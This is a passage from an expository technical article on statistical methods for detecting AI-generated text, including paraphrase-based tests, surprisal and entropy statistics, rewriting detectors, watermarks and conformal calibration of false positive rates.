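For $H_0(G_{0.1},\{O,G_\rho\})$, KL and Wasserstein distance tend to fall as the second temperature, $\rho$, rises. As $\rho$ rises, the paraphrases differ more from those generated at 0.1, until they differ from them nearly as much as the human originals do.

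But this does not mean that they approach the human originals. Boston and Washington are each about 200 miles from New York, but about 400 miles from each other.

The comparison with O as the anchor is more relevant because it tests whether the gap between human text and its paraphrases changes with temperature. The test rejected the hypothesis of no change in 40 of 64 cases (63%), about twice the rate for the parallel runs, so temperature probably has some effect on the gap. Park and colleagues instead emphasise that the test accepts this hypothesis relatively often, and suggest that the gap is already so wide at a temperature of 0.1 that raising it adds little. Without the direction of the differences, we cannot tell from the p-values which temperature comes closest to human writing.

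### The missing human paraphrases

All the paraphrases in the experiment come from GPT-3.5, so the results cannot separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of paraphrasing. If a person paraphrased 32,084 hotel reviews and then paraphrased the results, the first round might also change the text more than the second. For example, if a review mentions that the room had no mini fridge and the first paraphrase omits this, the second cannot restore it, whether a person or a model writes it.

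This concern is serious because Park and colleagues use the embeddings to capture differences in content, not word use. The clusters of reviews may largely reflect what guests discuss. If so, a change in the clusters could mean that GPT-3.5 dropped or added subjects, and would be weak evidence of whether its sentences sound human.

A control would need people to paraphrase the same originals. A tester could then randomly swap GPT-3.5's versions with theirs, as in the safer test of G against G′. This would directly test whether GPT-3.5's writing is human-like, without assuming how far a second paraphrase should move.

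Such a control was feasible, at least for short texts. *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection* (Lau and Zubiaga, 2024) draws its human originals and human paraphrases from existing collections of news sentences, tweets and Quora questions. Quora was also one of Park and colleagues' sources. The match would be imperfect because two people who happen to ask the same question have not deliberately paraphrased each other.

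The control's result is hard to predict. *Paraphrase Detection* (2023) compares 12 collections of human and machine paraphrases and finds that machine paraphrases are closer in meaning to their originals than human ones are. If that holds for hotel reviews, human paraphrases could lie further from O than G does. A wide gap between O and G would then be a poor sign of machine writing.

### What repeated paraphrasing does to any text

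The argument behind $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ is that the gaps from O to G and from G to S should be equal if machine text is human-like. There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat repeated paraphrasing as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the result of the previous one. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two distributions of text, and let $XP$ and $YP$ be the distributions after one round of paraphrasing by the same model with the same prompt and settings. Then

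$$\mathrm{KL}(XP\,\|\,YP) \le \mathrm{KL}(X\,\|\,Y)$$

so paraphrasing can never increase the KL divergence between two bodies of text. Now let $X$ be the distribution of O and $Y$ that of G. One round of paraphrasing turns O into G and G into S, so the inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,S) \le \mathrm{KL}(O\,\|\,G)$$

The second gap cannot be wider than the first, whoever wrote the originals.

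A small example shows how unequal the gaps can be. Suppose every review is either casual or polished, and 90% of the originals are casual. The paraphraser polishes 70% of the casual reviews and makes 10% of the polished ones casual.

| | O | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 28% | 15.6% |
| Polished | 10% | 72% | 84.4% |

KL is 0.85 from O to G but 0.05 from G to S. The calculation would be the same if another language model with casual habits had written the originals, or if the paraphraser were a human editor who preferred formal wording. The two KL values are equal if O has the mix of forms that the paraphraser leaves unchanged, which is 12.5% casual in this example. A large difference between the values shows that the originals are not typical of the paraphraser's output, but not that they are human or that the paraphraser is a machine.

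The inequality concerns the KL divergence between whole distributions of text, but Park and colleagues measure the gap by how well clusters fit, so the inequality need not hold for their gap. Still, experiments with real paraphrasers show much the same pattern.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, took texts by people and by six language models and had each of several programs paraphrase them three times in a row. They then used a classifier trained on the original texts to identify the source of each version. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one round, 0.31 after the second and 0.29 after the third. Six of the seven sources were machines, so a large first change followed by small ones is not peculiar to human originals.

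The same study's measurements of style show a similar pattern. In posts from a Reddit debating forum, paraphrasing by ChatGPT moved the style of every source, including other language models, closer to ChatGPT's own. Across the datasets, human texts kept their original style through repeated paraphrasing better than texts by Google's PaLM2 and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B did. In a test based on this measure, some machine text would look less like ChatGPT's than human text does.

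Chains of paraphrases may also settle into fixed forms. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* followed sentences through 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that models tend to alternate between two versions. After the first round, most changes replaced words or phrases with synonyms. The pattern persisted across different prompts, models and temperatures. However, the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round. This probably strengthened the cycle, since picking a candidate at random weakened it.

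Geng and colleagues found less uniform results over 50 rounds. When the model always picked the most probable token, sentences soon began to repeat. At a temperature of 0.7, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer, and whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word. New sentences may still be close to old ones, though. In an example from *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a sentence about music's "remarkable ability to bridge cultural divides" kept its basic form through more than a dozen rewrites.

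If fixed forms explained the results of Park and colleagues, the test should reject $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ most often at low temperatures, where chains settle fastest. It rejected 15, 12, 15, 13 and 15 times out of 16 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.5, with no such trend. S is also only the second paraphrase, when few chains will have settled completely. Fixed forms are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would be enough to explain the results if the first paraphrase changed text from any unfamiliar source more than the second did.

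### Newer models and a partial human control

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its paraphrases are weak evidence of how a current model writes. Researchers still use it, as in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, from May 2026. That study chose at random among ten prompts based on a survey of how colleagues and students improve their own texts, while Park and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase.

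A paired study with newer models comes closer to the missing control. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, so they had human and machine revisions of the same drafts.

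The researchers converted all the texts into embeddings and plotted how far, and in what direction, each revision moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved much further, mostly in the same direction, and ended up in a region with no human essays. This held across several embedding models and prompts. The shifts were large even when the models were told to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits.

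Word counts gave a similar result. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each draft's distribution of words and that of its revision. For the students, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. For Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least among the three models, it averaged 0.476, and for many of GPT-5-mini's revisions it was above 0.7. (Values above 0.693 are possible because the scale here is not the one with natural logarithms.)

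This is better evidence of a distinctive machine style than a comparison of O, G and S, because it includes a human alternative to the machine's text. The shared direction is especially informative because heavy editing alone would not move different essays the same way. But the students were revising their own work, not paraphrasing it, and had reason to leave most of it alone. A human editor might have rewritten far more. The sample is also only 86 essays, all arguing about one subject.

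A distinctive style in newer models would fit with *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), which finds that instruction-tuned models write in a dense, noun-heavy style even when prompted to match informal speech or writing. Such a style would explain why GPT-3.5 changes a chatty hotel review in a consistent way, but it doesn't show that the anchored test detected this change rather than a loss of content.

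### Why it is not a detector

For these four corpora, the experiment supports the limited claim that the clusters of human originals and of second paraphrases fit GPT-3.5's first paraphrases differently more often than chance differences between parallel runs would explain. A distinctive machine style is a plausible cause, but so is the tendency of a first paraphrase to change any unfamiliar text more than a second one does.

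Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures "only indirect evidence of disparity", which may reduce its power. The test compares O with G only through their relations to a third dataset. Low power was hardly a problem in their own data, where the test rejected $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$ in all 80 cases. The bigger problem with comparing them indirectly is that a rejection has several possible meanings.

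The test also cannot classify a single unknown review. K-means needs many texts to form clusters, the p-value describes an average over thousands of pairs, and the moderator would not have the original.

A moderator with a large corpus of unknown origin could put it in the place of O, have GPT-3.5 paraphrase it twice, and test $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$. A rejection would suggest that the corpus is unlike GPT-3.5's paraphrases, either because people wrote it or because another model did. Failing to reject would be the suspicious result, so the significance level would not limit false accusations. Park and colleagues in effect ran this procedure 80 times on text they took to be human, and the test failed to reject in ten cases.

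## Testing a single text

A teacher with one essay has no original to pair it with and no other samples from its author. The evidence for a test on a single text therefore has to come from that text's tokens.

### The best possible test

Suppose the tester knows the probability $P(x)$ that a person would write the text $x$ and the probability $Q(x)$ that a given language model would. The likelihood ratio test rejects the null hypothesis that a person wrote $x$ when $Q(x)/P(x)$ is above a cut-off. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, no other test with the same false positive rate has more power.

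Both probabilities are products over the tokens, each given the tokens before it. The table uses invented probabilities for a four-token text.

| Token | Probability, person | Probability, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| room | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| cozy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Whole text | 0.00016 | 0.0024 | 15 |

The text is 15 times as probable for the model as for a person. If the last word were "loud", with a probability of 0.04 for a person and 0.01 for the model, the ratio would be 0.94, which slightly favours a human author.

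With a cut-off of $c$ on the ratio, the test flags a human text with probability at most $1/c$. This is because texts with a ratio of at least $c$ are at least $c$ times as probable under the model as under the human distribution, and their total probability under the model cannot exceed 1. The p-value for a ratio of 15 is therefore at most 1/15, or about 0.067, which does not guarantee a rejection at the 0.05 level. The exact p-value may be much lower, but finding it requires adding up the human probabilities of all four-token texts with a ratio of 15 or more. Longer texts give stronger evidence because the logarithms of the token ratios add up, and Stein's lemma describes how fast the miss rate falls with length if the tokens are independent.

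In practice, nobody knows $P$. The probability that a person writes "cozy" depends on the person, the hotel and the reader they have in mind. $Q$ is easier to find, but only for a tester who knows which model to suspect and what prompt it received. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) notes that anyone can compute token probabilities with open models such as Llama and Qwen, and that several companies' APIs return them but Anthropic's Claude API does not.

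To find which of several known models wrote a text, the tester can compute the probability each model assigns to it. Radvand and colleagues attribute the text to whichever model assigns it the highest probability, which for two models is a likelihood ratio test with a cut-off of 1. They tried this on Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen, taking each in turn as the suspect. The test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to the suspect. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its encyclopaedia passages, but no more than 4% for any other model. Llama 3's close relation to Llama 2 might explain its higher miss rates, but the test missed none of Llama 2's texts.

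### Comparing surprise with expected surprise

Without $P$, a high probability under the model doesn't reliably show that a text is machine-generated, because some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. On paragraphs from Wikipedia, Radvand and colleagues found that using probability alone caught between 1% and 5% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

Their own statistic corrects for predictability. Let $q_n$ be the model's distribution for token $n$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens, the statistic is

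$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[-\ln q_n(x_n) - H(q_n)\bigr], \qquad H(q_n) = -\sum_y q_n(y)\ln q_n(y)$$

The first term is the surprisal of the token that actually appears. The second, the entropy, is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model considers only three words after "The room was", so that the entropy is 0.80 nats:

| Next word | Model's probability | Surprisal | Surprisal minus entropy |
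|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| cozy | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| loud | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.50 |

If the model writes the text, it picks words with these probabilities, and the last column averages zero. If people instead pick "clean" 40% of the time and each of the other two words 30% of the time, the column averages 0.51. Over many such positions, $D$ will settle near 0 for the model and near 0.51 for people.

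The null hypothesis is that something other than this particular model produced the text, and the test rejects it when $D$ is within a tolerance $t$ of zero. A false positive means attributing text to the model that it did not produce. If the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the text may still be machine-written, because another language model could have produced it.

### Why the errors fall exponentially

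The tokens of a text are not independent, so the usual theorems about averages do not apply. But if the model wrote the text, each term in $D$ has an average of zero whatever tokens came before it, which makes the terms a martingale difference sequence. Positive and negative terms therefore still tend to cancel, and a large average becomes exponentially less likely as the text grows.

In the simplest version of the bound, Radvand and colleagues treat every token probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and correct for the resulting bias. No surprisal then exceeds $L = \ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, and if the model wrote the text,

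$$\Pr(|D| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2Nt^2}{L^2}\right)$$

The same kind of bound holds for other sources, but $D$ settles around a different value. If this value is at least 1 nat from zero and the tolerance is 0.5, both error rates are at most $2\exp(-N/95.4)$. It follows that 506 tokens guarantee error rates of at most 1%, and 726 tokens guarantee 0.1%. If the separation is only 0.5 nats and the tester halves the tolerance to 0.25, the 1% guarantee requires 2,023 tokens. These figures depend heavily on the limit on surprisal. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, the paper's main bound guarantees a miss rate of 1% only for texts of at least 165,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

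In general, no test's error rates can fall faster than exponentially with the length of the text. For some pairs of sources, the two error rates on a text of $N$ tokens must add up to at least $\tfrac12\exp(-N\,\mathrm{KL})$, where KL is the KL divergence per token between the sources.

The guarantee against false positives covers only writers whose text has a different average surprisal under the model than the model's own text. In the three-word example, a person who writes "clean" 64.5% of the time, "cozy" 35.5% of the time and never "loud" has an average $D$ of zero. The likelihood ratio test could distinguish this person from the model, since the KL divergence between them is 0.15 nats per token, but a test based on $D$ would flag nearly all of the person's sufficiently long texts. The teacher cannot check whether a particular student meets this condition, because that would require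 a lot of writing known to be the student's own.

The model's settings also affect $D$. If the user generates the text at a temperature of 0.5 and the tester computes probabilities at a temperature of 1, $D$ averages −0.32 in the example. A test with a tolerance of 0.25 would then fail to flag the model's own text. A one-sided test, which flags any value of $D$ below the threshold, would flag it. Radvand and colleagues used the one-sided version in their experiments on human and machine text for a different reason, which was that the first 30 tokens of every machine text were human-written.

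A tester who can query the model but not read its probabilities can estimate them by sampling. At each position in the text, the tester gives the model the prompt and the text so far, then draws the next token many times. With 1,000 draws per position, a 300-token text requires 300,000 draws. On short stories by Llama 3, this worked almost as well as using exact probabilities. On Wikipedia-style texts by the same model, it caught 50% of them at a false positive rate of at most 1%, while exact probabilities caught 87%. The proof for this version also assumes more draws than anyone could collect, over 50 billion per position for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

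### AdaDetectGPT and its witness function

Fast-DetectGPT, one of the detectors in the experiments on sampling settings, uses almost the same quantity. When one model supplies all the probabilities, its statistic is $-ND$ divided by the standard deviation that the model itself would expect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, keep this form but first pass each log-probability through a function $w$, the witness function, which they learn from data:

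$$T_w = \frac{\sum_n\bigl[w(\ln q_n(x_n)) - \mathbb{E}\,w(\ln q_n(\tilde X_n))\bigr]}{\sqrt{\sum_n \mathrm{Var}\,w(\ln q_n(\tilde X_n))}}$$

where $\tilde X_n$ is a random draw from the model's predictions at position $n$. A high value points to the model.

The witness function can distinguish the writer who never uses "loud" from the model, even though their average surprisal is identical. Let $w$ be −1 for words to which the model assigns a probability of 0.2, and 0 for all others. The average of $w$ is −0.2 for the model and −0.355 for this writer.

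The paper illustrates the idea with a language of only two tokens, 1 and 0. Even if people and a machine use them at very different rates, the average difference in log-probability shrinks to zero as the machine's rate approaches one half. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the denominator of $T_w$ shrinks by the same factor. With two tokens, a witness function can change only the sign of the statistic, and it needs at least three different probabilities to do more.

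Zhou and colleagues learn $w$ by building it from smooth curve segments called B-splines and choosing the combination that maximises the gap between machine and human averages, divided by a standard deviation. They find this combination by solving a system of linear equations, which usually takes less than a minute.

The null hypothesis is, in effect, that the model wrote the text. If it did, the martingale central limit theorem implies that $T_w$ is approximately standard normal for long texts, so a threshold of −1.645 should miss about 5% of the model's texts. This does not limit the share of human texts that are wrongly flagged. If human texts score −3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the same threshold flags 9% of them. If they average −1, it flags 74%.

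Zhou and colleagues prove only a relative bound on the false positive rate. With enough human training texts, the rate comes close to that of the best witness function in the chosen class, but that function may also flag many human-written texts. The theory also assumes that the tester has the generating model's probabilities, and that the variance expected under the model over a text stabilizes as the text grows. Even under these assumptions, the bound on misses exceeds the target by terms of unknown size. One term is proportional to $\ln N/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.37 for a 200-token text and 0.09 for a 10,000-token text.

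### A detector that controls false positives

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues, largely the same researchers, published the detector whose p-values rank a new text among human texts. The detector, which they host online as StatDetectLLM, replaces the single witness function with a fine-tuned language model that scores each token in its context. It can therefore learn that a person always writes "tidy" where the model is equally likely to write "clean". A witness function would miss this preference because it has to treat two words alike if the model gives them the same probability.

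For training, the researchers collected more than 370,000 human texts from eight domains, all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rewrite, polish, expand or summarise such texts. Training maximises the difference between the average machine score and the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, much as in a two-sample $t$ test.

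The central limit theorem cannot give a threshold for human texts because their tokens do not come from the model's predictions. StatDetectLLM therefore ranks each text within its domain, an approach closely related to conformal thresholds. Poor training reduces the test's power but does not invalidate the p-values. If the user does not name a domain, the website reports the largest p-value from the eight domains. A human-written essay will not be flagged if its score would be ordinary in any one of them, but machine text becomes harder to detect.

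At a significance level of 0.01, the false positive rate ranged from 0 to 2.7% across the eight domains, and power ranged from 83% to 99%. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/150, so each domain probably had 150 human test texts, and the 2.7% for news would be four articles. An excess of that size in one domain out of eight is not surprising. On GPT-4's texts from RAID, power was only 45%.

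### Altering the suspect text

Another way to judge a single text is to compare its log-probability under a model with those of slightly altered versions. DetectGPT (Mitchell et al., 2023) produces many such versions with a similar meaning, subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original, and divides the difference by their standard deviation. The idea is that a model's own wording tends to be more probable than nearby alternatives, so changes usually lower its probability, while changes to human wording can raise or lower it.

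Suppose a machine text has a log-probability of −120 and five altered versions have −130, −128, −134, −126 and −132. Their average is −130 and their standard deviation is 3.2, so the score is 3.2. A human text with −150, whose altered versions have −152, −147, −151, −149 and −153, scores only 0.2.

Creating and scoring the altered versions is slow. Fast-DetectGPT instead uses the model's probabilities for alternative tokens at each position. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it was both faster and more accurate than DetectGPT. On Wikipedia-style text generated by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for DetectGPT.

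Ranking the original among its altered versions gives a valid p-value only if a human original and its altered versions are exchangeable. They are not, because a person wrote the original and a program altered it. If the program's changes are slightly clumsy, a human original could easily rank above all 99 of its altered versions. Tests of this kind therefore need human reference texts too.

### Rewriting and the geometry behind it

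Later detectors have a language model rewrite the whole text, then measure how far the rewrite is from the original. They rely on the observation that a model changes its own text less than it changes human text. *Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference geometrically.

They treat every text as a point in a space with distances and angles, and assume that everything the model can write lies in a smaller subspace $\mathcal{M}$. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the point of $\mathcal{M}$ closest to $x$. They assume that machine texts are distributed like the projections $\Pi(x)$ of human texts, and that a rewrite of $x$ is

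$$R(x) = \Pi(x) + e$$

where $e$ is a small random change that stays within $\mathcal{M}$. Rewriting thus moves a text onto the model's territory and then shifts it a little.

Suppose $\mathcal{M}$ is the horizontal axis of a plane. A human text at (3, 2) projects to (3, 0), and a random change of 0.5 puts the rewrite at (3.5, 0), which is 2.06 from the original. The same change moves a machine text on the axis at (3, 0) by 0.5. The paper proves that under these assumptions the average distance for human texts is at least as large as for machine texts, with equality only if all human texts also lie in $\mathcal{M}$.

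The picture also suggests why rewriting might work when the tester does not know the prompt. A different prompt could put the machine text at (6, 0) instead of (3, 0), but the text would still be on the axis, and rewriting would still move it only 0.5. A score based on log-probability, however, changes with the prompt.

In the notation for paired corpora, a rewriting detector turns a human text into a pair from O and G, and a machine text into a pair from G and S. It therefore relies on the same premise as the anchored test of Park and colleagues, that the gap between O and G is wider than the gap between G and S. A paired corpus supplies both gaps for every text, so the effect of each review's subject largely cancels out. But a tester with one suspect text can measure only one gap and must compare it with gaps from other texts, which may differ in subject. A short, plain note, for example,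 may change very little when rewritten because there are few other ways to put it.

As with the anchored test, a suspect text written by another language model may lie as far from $\mathcal{M}$ as human text does, and a small gap from rewriting shows only that the text resembles the rewriter's output. The test also requires the random change to be small, which is doubtful at high temperatures, where GPT-3.5 added hotel staff to a review that never mentioned them.

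### Learning the distance

Most rewriting detectors measure the gap with a fixed distance, such as the number of edits between the two versions. Zhou and colleagues show that the ideal distance would be zero between any two texts in $\mathcal{M}$, and as large as possible between a text in $\mathcal{M}$ and a human text outside it. Learn-to-Distance approximates this with

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \left|\frac{\ln p_\phi(x_1)}{N_1} - \frac{\ln p_\phi(x_2)}{N_2}\right|$$

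where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths in tokens and $p_\phi$ is a language model that the researchers fine-tune to make the average distance between text and rewrite large for human texts and small for machine ones.

If the training succeeded perfectly, $p_\phi$ would give all machine text the same average log-probability per token, say −2.3. Every rewrite is machine text, so it would also score −2.3. The distance would then depend only on the suspect text's score, and the tester could skip the rewriting. The rewrite is useful to the extent that training falls short. For instance, if machine texts about medicine and hotels still score differently, the rewrite provides a baseline on the suspect text's subject.

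Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 24 datasets and seven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They report average relative improvements of 57.8% to 80.6% over the strongest of 12 other detectors, depending on the model. In their earlier papers, relative improvement means the share of the gap between the other detector's AUROC and a perfect score that the new method closes. If the same definition applies here, an 80% improvement would raise an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. The learned distance also improved on a fixed one by 97.1% on average, which is consistent with most of the improvement coming from the trained score.

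### The methods compared

Radvand and colleagues took 500 human texts from each of three collections and had three open models continue the first 30 tokens of each text, up to a length of 300 tokens. The table shows the share of machine texts that each statistic detected at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Text | Model | Log-probability alone | Binoculars | Surprisal minus entropy ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
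| BBC news | Llama 3 (8B) | 89% | 99% | 97% |
| BBC news | GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 2% | 89% | 100% |
| BBC news | Qwen (32B) | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3 (8B) | 1% | 96% | 96% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 5% | 86% | 92% |
| Wikipedia | Qwen (32B) | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| Reddit stories | Llama 3 (8B) | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Reddit stories | GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 46% | 99% | 99% |
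| Reddit stories | Qwen (32B) | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Subtracting the entropy helps most on factual text, where a person and a model have little choice of what to write next. However, $D$ used the generating model's own probabilities, which Binoculars does not need. The thresholds also come from the human texts in the experiment, not from the theorem, and a 1% rate among 500 texts is five texts.

AdaDetectGPT improved on Fast-DetectGPT in every white-box comparison in its main table, which covers five older open models. The improvement of "up to 37%" reported in the abstract is again a share of the remaining gap, and corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.897 to 0.935 on stories by GPT-2. On text by GPT-4o, with Google's Gemma 2 models supplying the probabilities, the average AUROC rose only from 0.957 to 0.959.

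Zhou and colleagues later found the reverse ranking. On the human and GPT-4 texts from RAID, AdaDetectGPT's AUROC was 0.688, below even plain log-probability's 0.831. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.862, Binoculars 0.875 and StatDetectLLM 0.954. A witness function that improves detection on familiar datasets can therefore worsen it on unfamiliar ones. R-Detect also did much worse when other researchers reran it.

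### A scoring model unlike the generator

Usually the tester does not know which model to suspect and has to score the text with another one, a surrogate. None of the theorems about $D$ or $T_w$ then applies, because machine text no longer averages zero. In the three-word example, suppose the generator still prefers "clean", but the surrogate gives "cozy" a probability of 0.7, "clean" 0.2 and "loud" 0.1. With only the scoring model changed, the average $D$ is 0.63 for the generator's text and 0.64 for human text, so the difference between them has nearly disappeared.

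Surrogates work when language models write more like each other than like people. Radvand and colleagues scored all of RAID, which contains texts by 11 models, using a version of Falcon with one billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 5%, their method caught 82.5% of unaltered machine texts, compared with 79.6% for Binoculars, 73.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and 85.0% for Originality, a commercial detector. It caught only 48.6% of machine texts in which words had been replaced with synonyms.

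Detection rates varied widely around these averages. The method caught 99.4% of texts by open chat models that always picked the most probable token, but 54.0% of texts that open models without chat training had sampled at random. Adding a repetition penalty to the second group raised the figure to 73.3%, while Binoculars caught 0.6% of those texts. The increase is hard to reconcile with a rule that flags only low values of $D$, because a repetition penalty can, according to the paper, raise surprisal more than entropy, which makes $D$ larger. The experiment may have used a different rule, such as one that also flags very high values.

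An unknown prompt has a similar effect to an unknown model. Suppose a user asks for a complaint about a noisy hotel, which raises the model's probability for "loud" from 0.1 to 0.8. The surprisal of "loud" is then 0.22, but a tester without the prompt calculates 2.30. This makes the text look more human than it should. Zhou and colleagues show this effect for Fast-DetectGPT on news that a model had rewritten. Its scores separated human and machine articles well only when the calculation included the prompt.

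### Short texts

In the three-word example, the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 0.70 for the model and 0.83 for people, while the averages are only 0.51 apart. If the positions are independent and a text's average surprisal is roughly normally distributed, a one-sided test with a false positive rate of 1% detects 34% of machine texts with 10 tokens, 90% with 30 tokens and 99% with 50. The guarantee requires far more tokens, about 1,900 for the same separation, to limit both errors to 1%. But a real text contains many tokens that everyone would choose, such as the "of" in "in front of", which add length but no evidence.

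Radvand and colleagues varied the text length from 10 to 150 tokens after the prompt. For news and stories, the share of machine texts detected at a 1% false positive rate was usually within two percentage points of its 150-token level by 20 to 30 tokens. Wikipedia-style text needed 50 to 100 tokens. Extra text adds little beyond these lengths, but the test isn't necessarily reliable there, since the detection rate can level off while it is still low.

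### Heavy-tailed scores

A single odd token can strongly affect the average surprisal of a short text. If the model gives a misspelled surname a probability of one in a million, its surprisal is 13.8, which adds 0.28 to the average over 50 tokens. A model rarely produces such tokens when it samples from its own predictions, so extreme averages are fairly uncommon in its own text. People often produce them, both in their own writing and when they add spelling mistakes to machine text to disguise it.

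Scores then have heavier tails than a normal curve, so extreme values are more common. This matters most at low false positive rates. Suppose a tester uses the normal curve to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, placing it 3.09 standard deviations from the average. If the scores actually follow Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, about 0.5% of human texts cross the threshold.

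T-Detect, a 2025 variant of Fast-DetectGPT, replaces the normal scaling with one based on Student's $t$ distribution. Radvand and colleagues address the same problem in their clipped version by capping each token's surprisal, so the misspelled surname would count for 6.9 nats instead of 13.8. StatDetectLLM's ranking requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it needs enough human texts to sample the tail, and a p-value as low as 0.001 requires at least 999 of them.

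## Keeping false accusations rare

A test's false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags as machine-generated, so limiting that rate requires knowing how human texts score. In a watermark test, the tester can work this out from the secret key, but in an indirect test the tester has to estimate it from a sample of human writing.

### A rate that follows from the key

In one common kind of watermark, the key marks half of the vocabulary before each token, and the program nudges the model towards the marked half. A person who does not know the key will use marked tokens about half the time, whatever their language, subject or style. A text of 200 tokens then has 100 marked tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the tester counts 130,

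$$z = \frac{130-100}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

The exact probability of 130 or more marked tokens is about 1 in 75,000. The tester can calculate this without seeing any human text.

The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. The marks usually depend on the preceding words, so a repeated phrase gets the same marks each time. A song lyric whose chorus happens to contain many marked tokens could get a high z. Counting each repeated phrase only once avoids the problem.

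### Ranking a text among human texts

An indirect test can get a similar guarantee from conformal calibration, which works much like StatDetectLLM's ranking:

1. Choose a detector and fix all its settings.
2. Collect $n$ texts that people certainly wrote, of the same kind as the text under test.
3. Score these texts and the new text, with higher scores for more machine-like writing.
4. Count the human texts that score at least as high as the new one, add 1, and divide by $n+1$ to get the p-value.

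Suppose a teacher has 99 essays from earlier years, and three of them score at least as high as a new essay. The p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If the new essay outscores all 99, the p-value is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 essays.

If a student wrote the new essay and all 100 essays are exchangeable, the new essay is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first with probability 1/100 and among the first five with probability 5/100. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof that also covers ties. For example, a detector that gives every essay the same score always produces a p-value of 1, so it never flags any essay, including machine-generated ones.

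Step 1 matters because if the detector's developers had used the 99 essays as training examples of human writing, those essays would probably get unusually human scores. A new human essay would then too easily score as more machine-like than they do.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of essays the teacher might have collected. If the teacher flags essays that outscore all 99, the long-run false positive rate will exceed 2% for about one set in seven. With 999 essays and the same 1% level, this happens for about one set in 200.

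### Other writers, genres and years

Exchangeability fails when the new text comes from a different population than the calibration texts. Suppose human scores follow a normal curve and the threshold flags 1% of human texts from the calibration population. If another group of human writers averages half a standard deviation higher, the test flags 3.4% of their texts, and at a full standard deviation higher, it flags 9.2%. A stricter level produces fewer false positives, but the actual rate exceeds the intended one by a larger factor. At the 0.1% level, the larger shift gives a rate of 1.8%, or 18 times the intended rate, compared with about 9 times at the 1% level.

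Mandap and colleagues prove that a shift can raise the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new populations. The bound is often loose. For a shift of one standard deviation, the distance between the two sets of scores is 0.38, so the bound allows the rate to rise to 39%. A tester also needs many texts from the new population to estimate this distance, and could calibrate on those texts instead.

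*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calibrated Binoculars to a 1% false positive rate on one collection of human text and tested it on others. False positive rates were relatively high after calibration on news, scientific abstracts or forum answers alone, and generally lower after calibration on collections that mix many genres. But calibrating on a mixed collection controls only the average rate across genres, so an overall rate of 1% could still mean 0% for news and 5% for poetry.

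Calibration essays from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human, but students' habits may have changed since then. Recent essays match current habits better, but machines may have written some of them. Suppose that five of the teacher's 99 calibration essays are machine-written and score higher than all the human ones. A new machine-written essay would then outscore all 99 only about one time in six, so a test at the 1% level would miss most cheating, though it would also falsely accuse fewer honest students.

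### Separate thresholds for separate lengths

Zhu and colleagues propose multiscaled conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration texts by length and ranks each new text only against those of similar length. In their data, longer texts tended to score higher. A single threshold therefore has to be high enough to avoid flagging long human texts, so it misses short machine texts.

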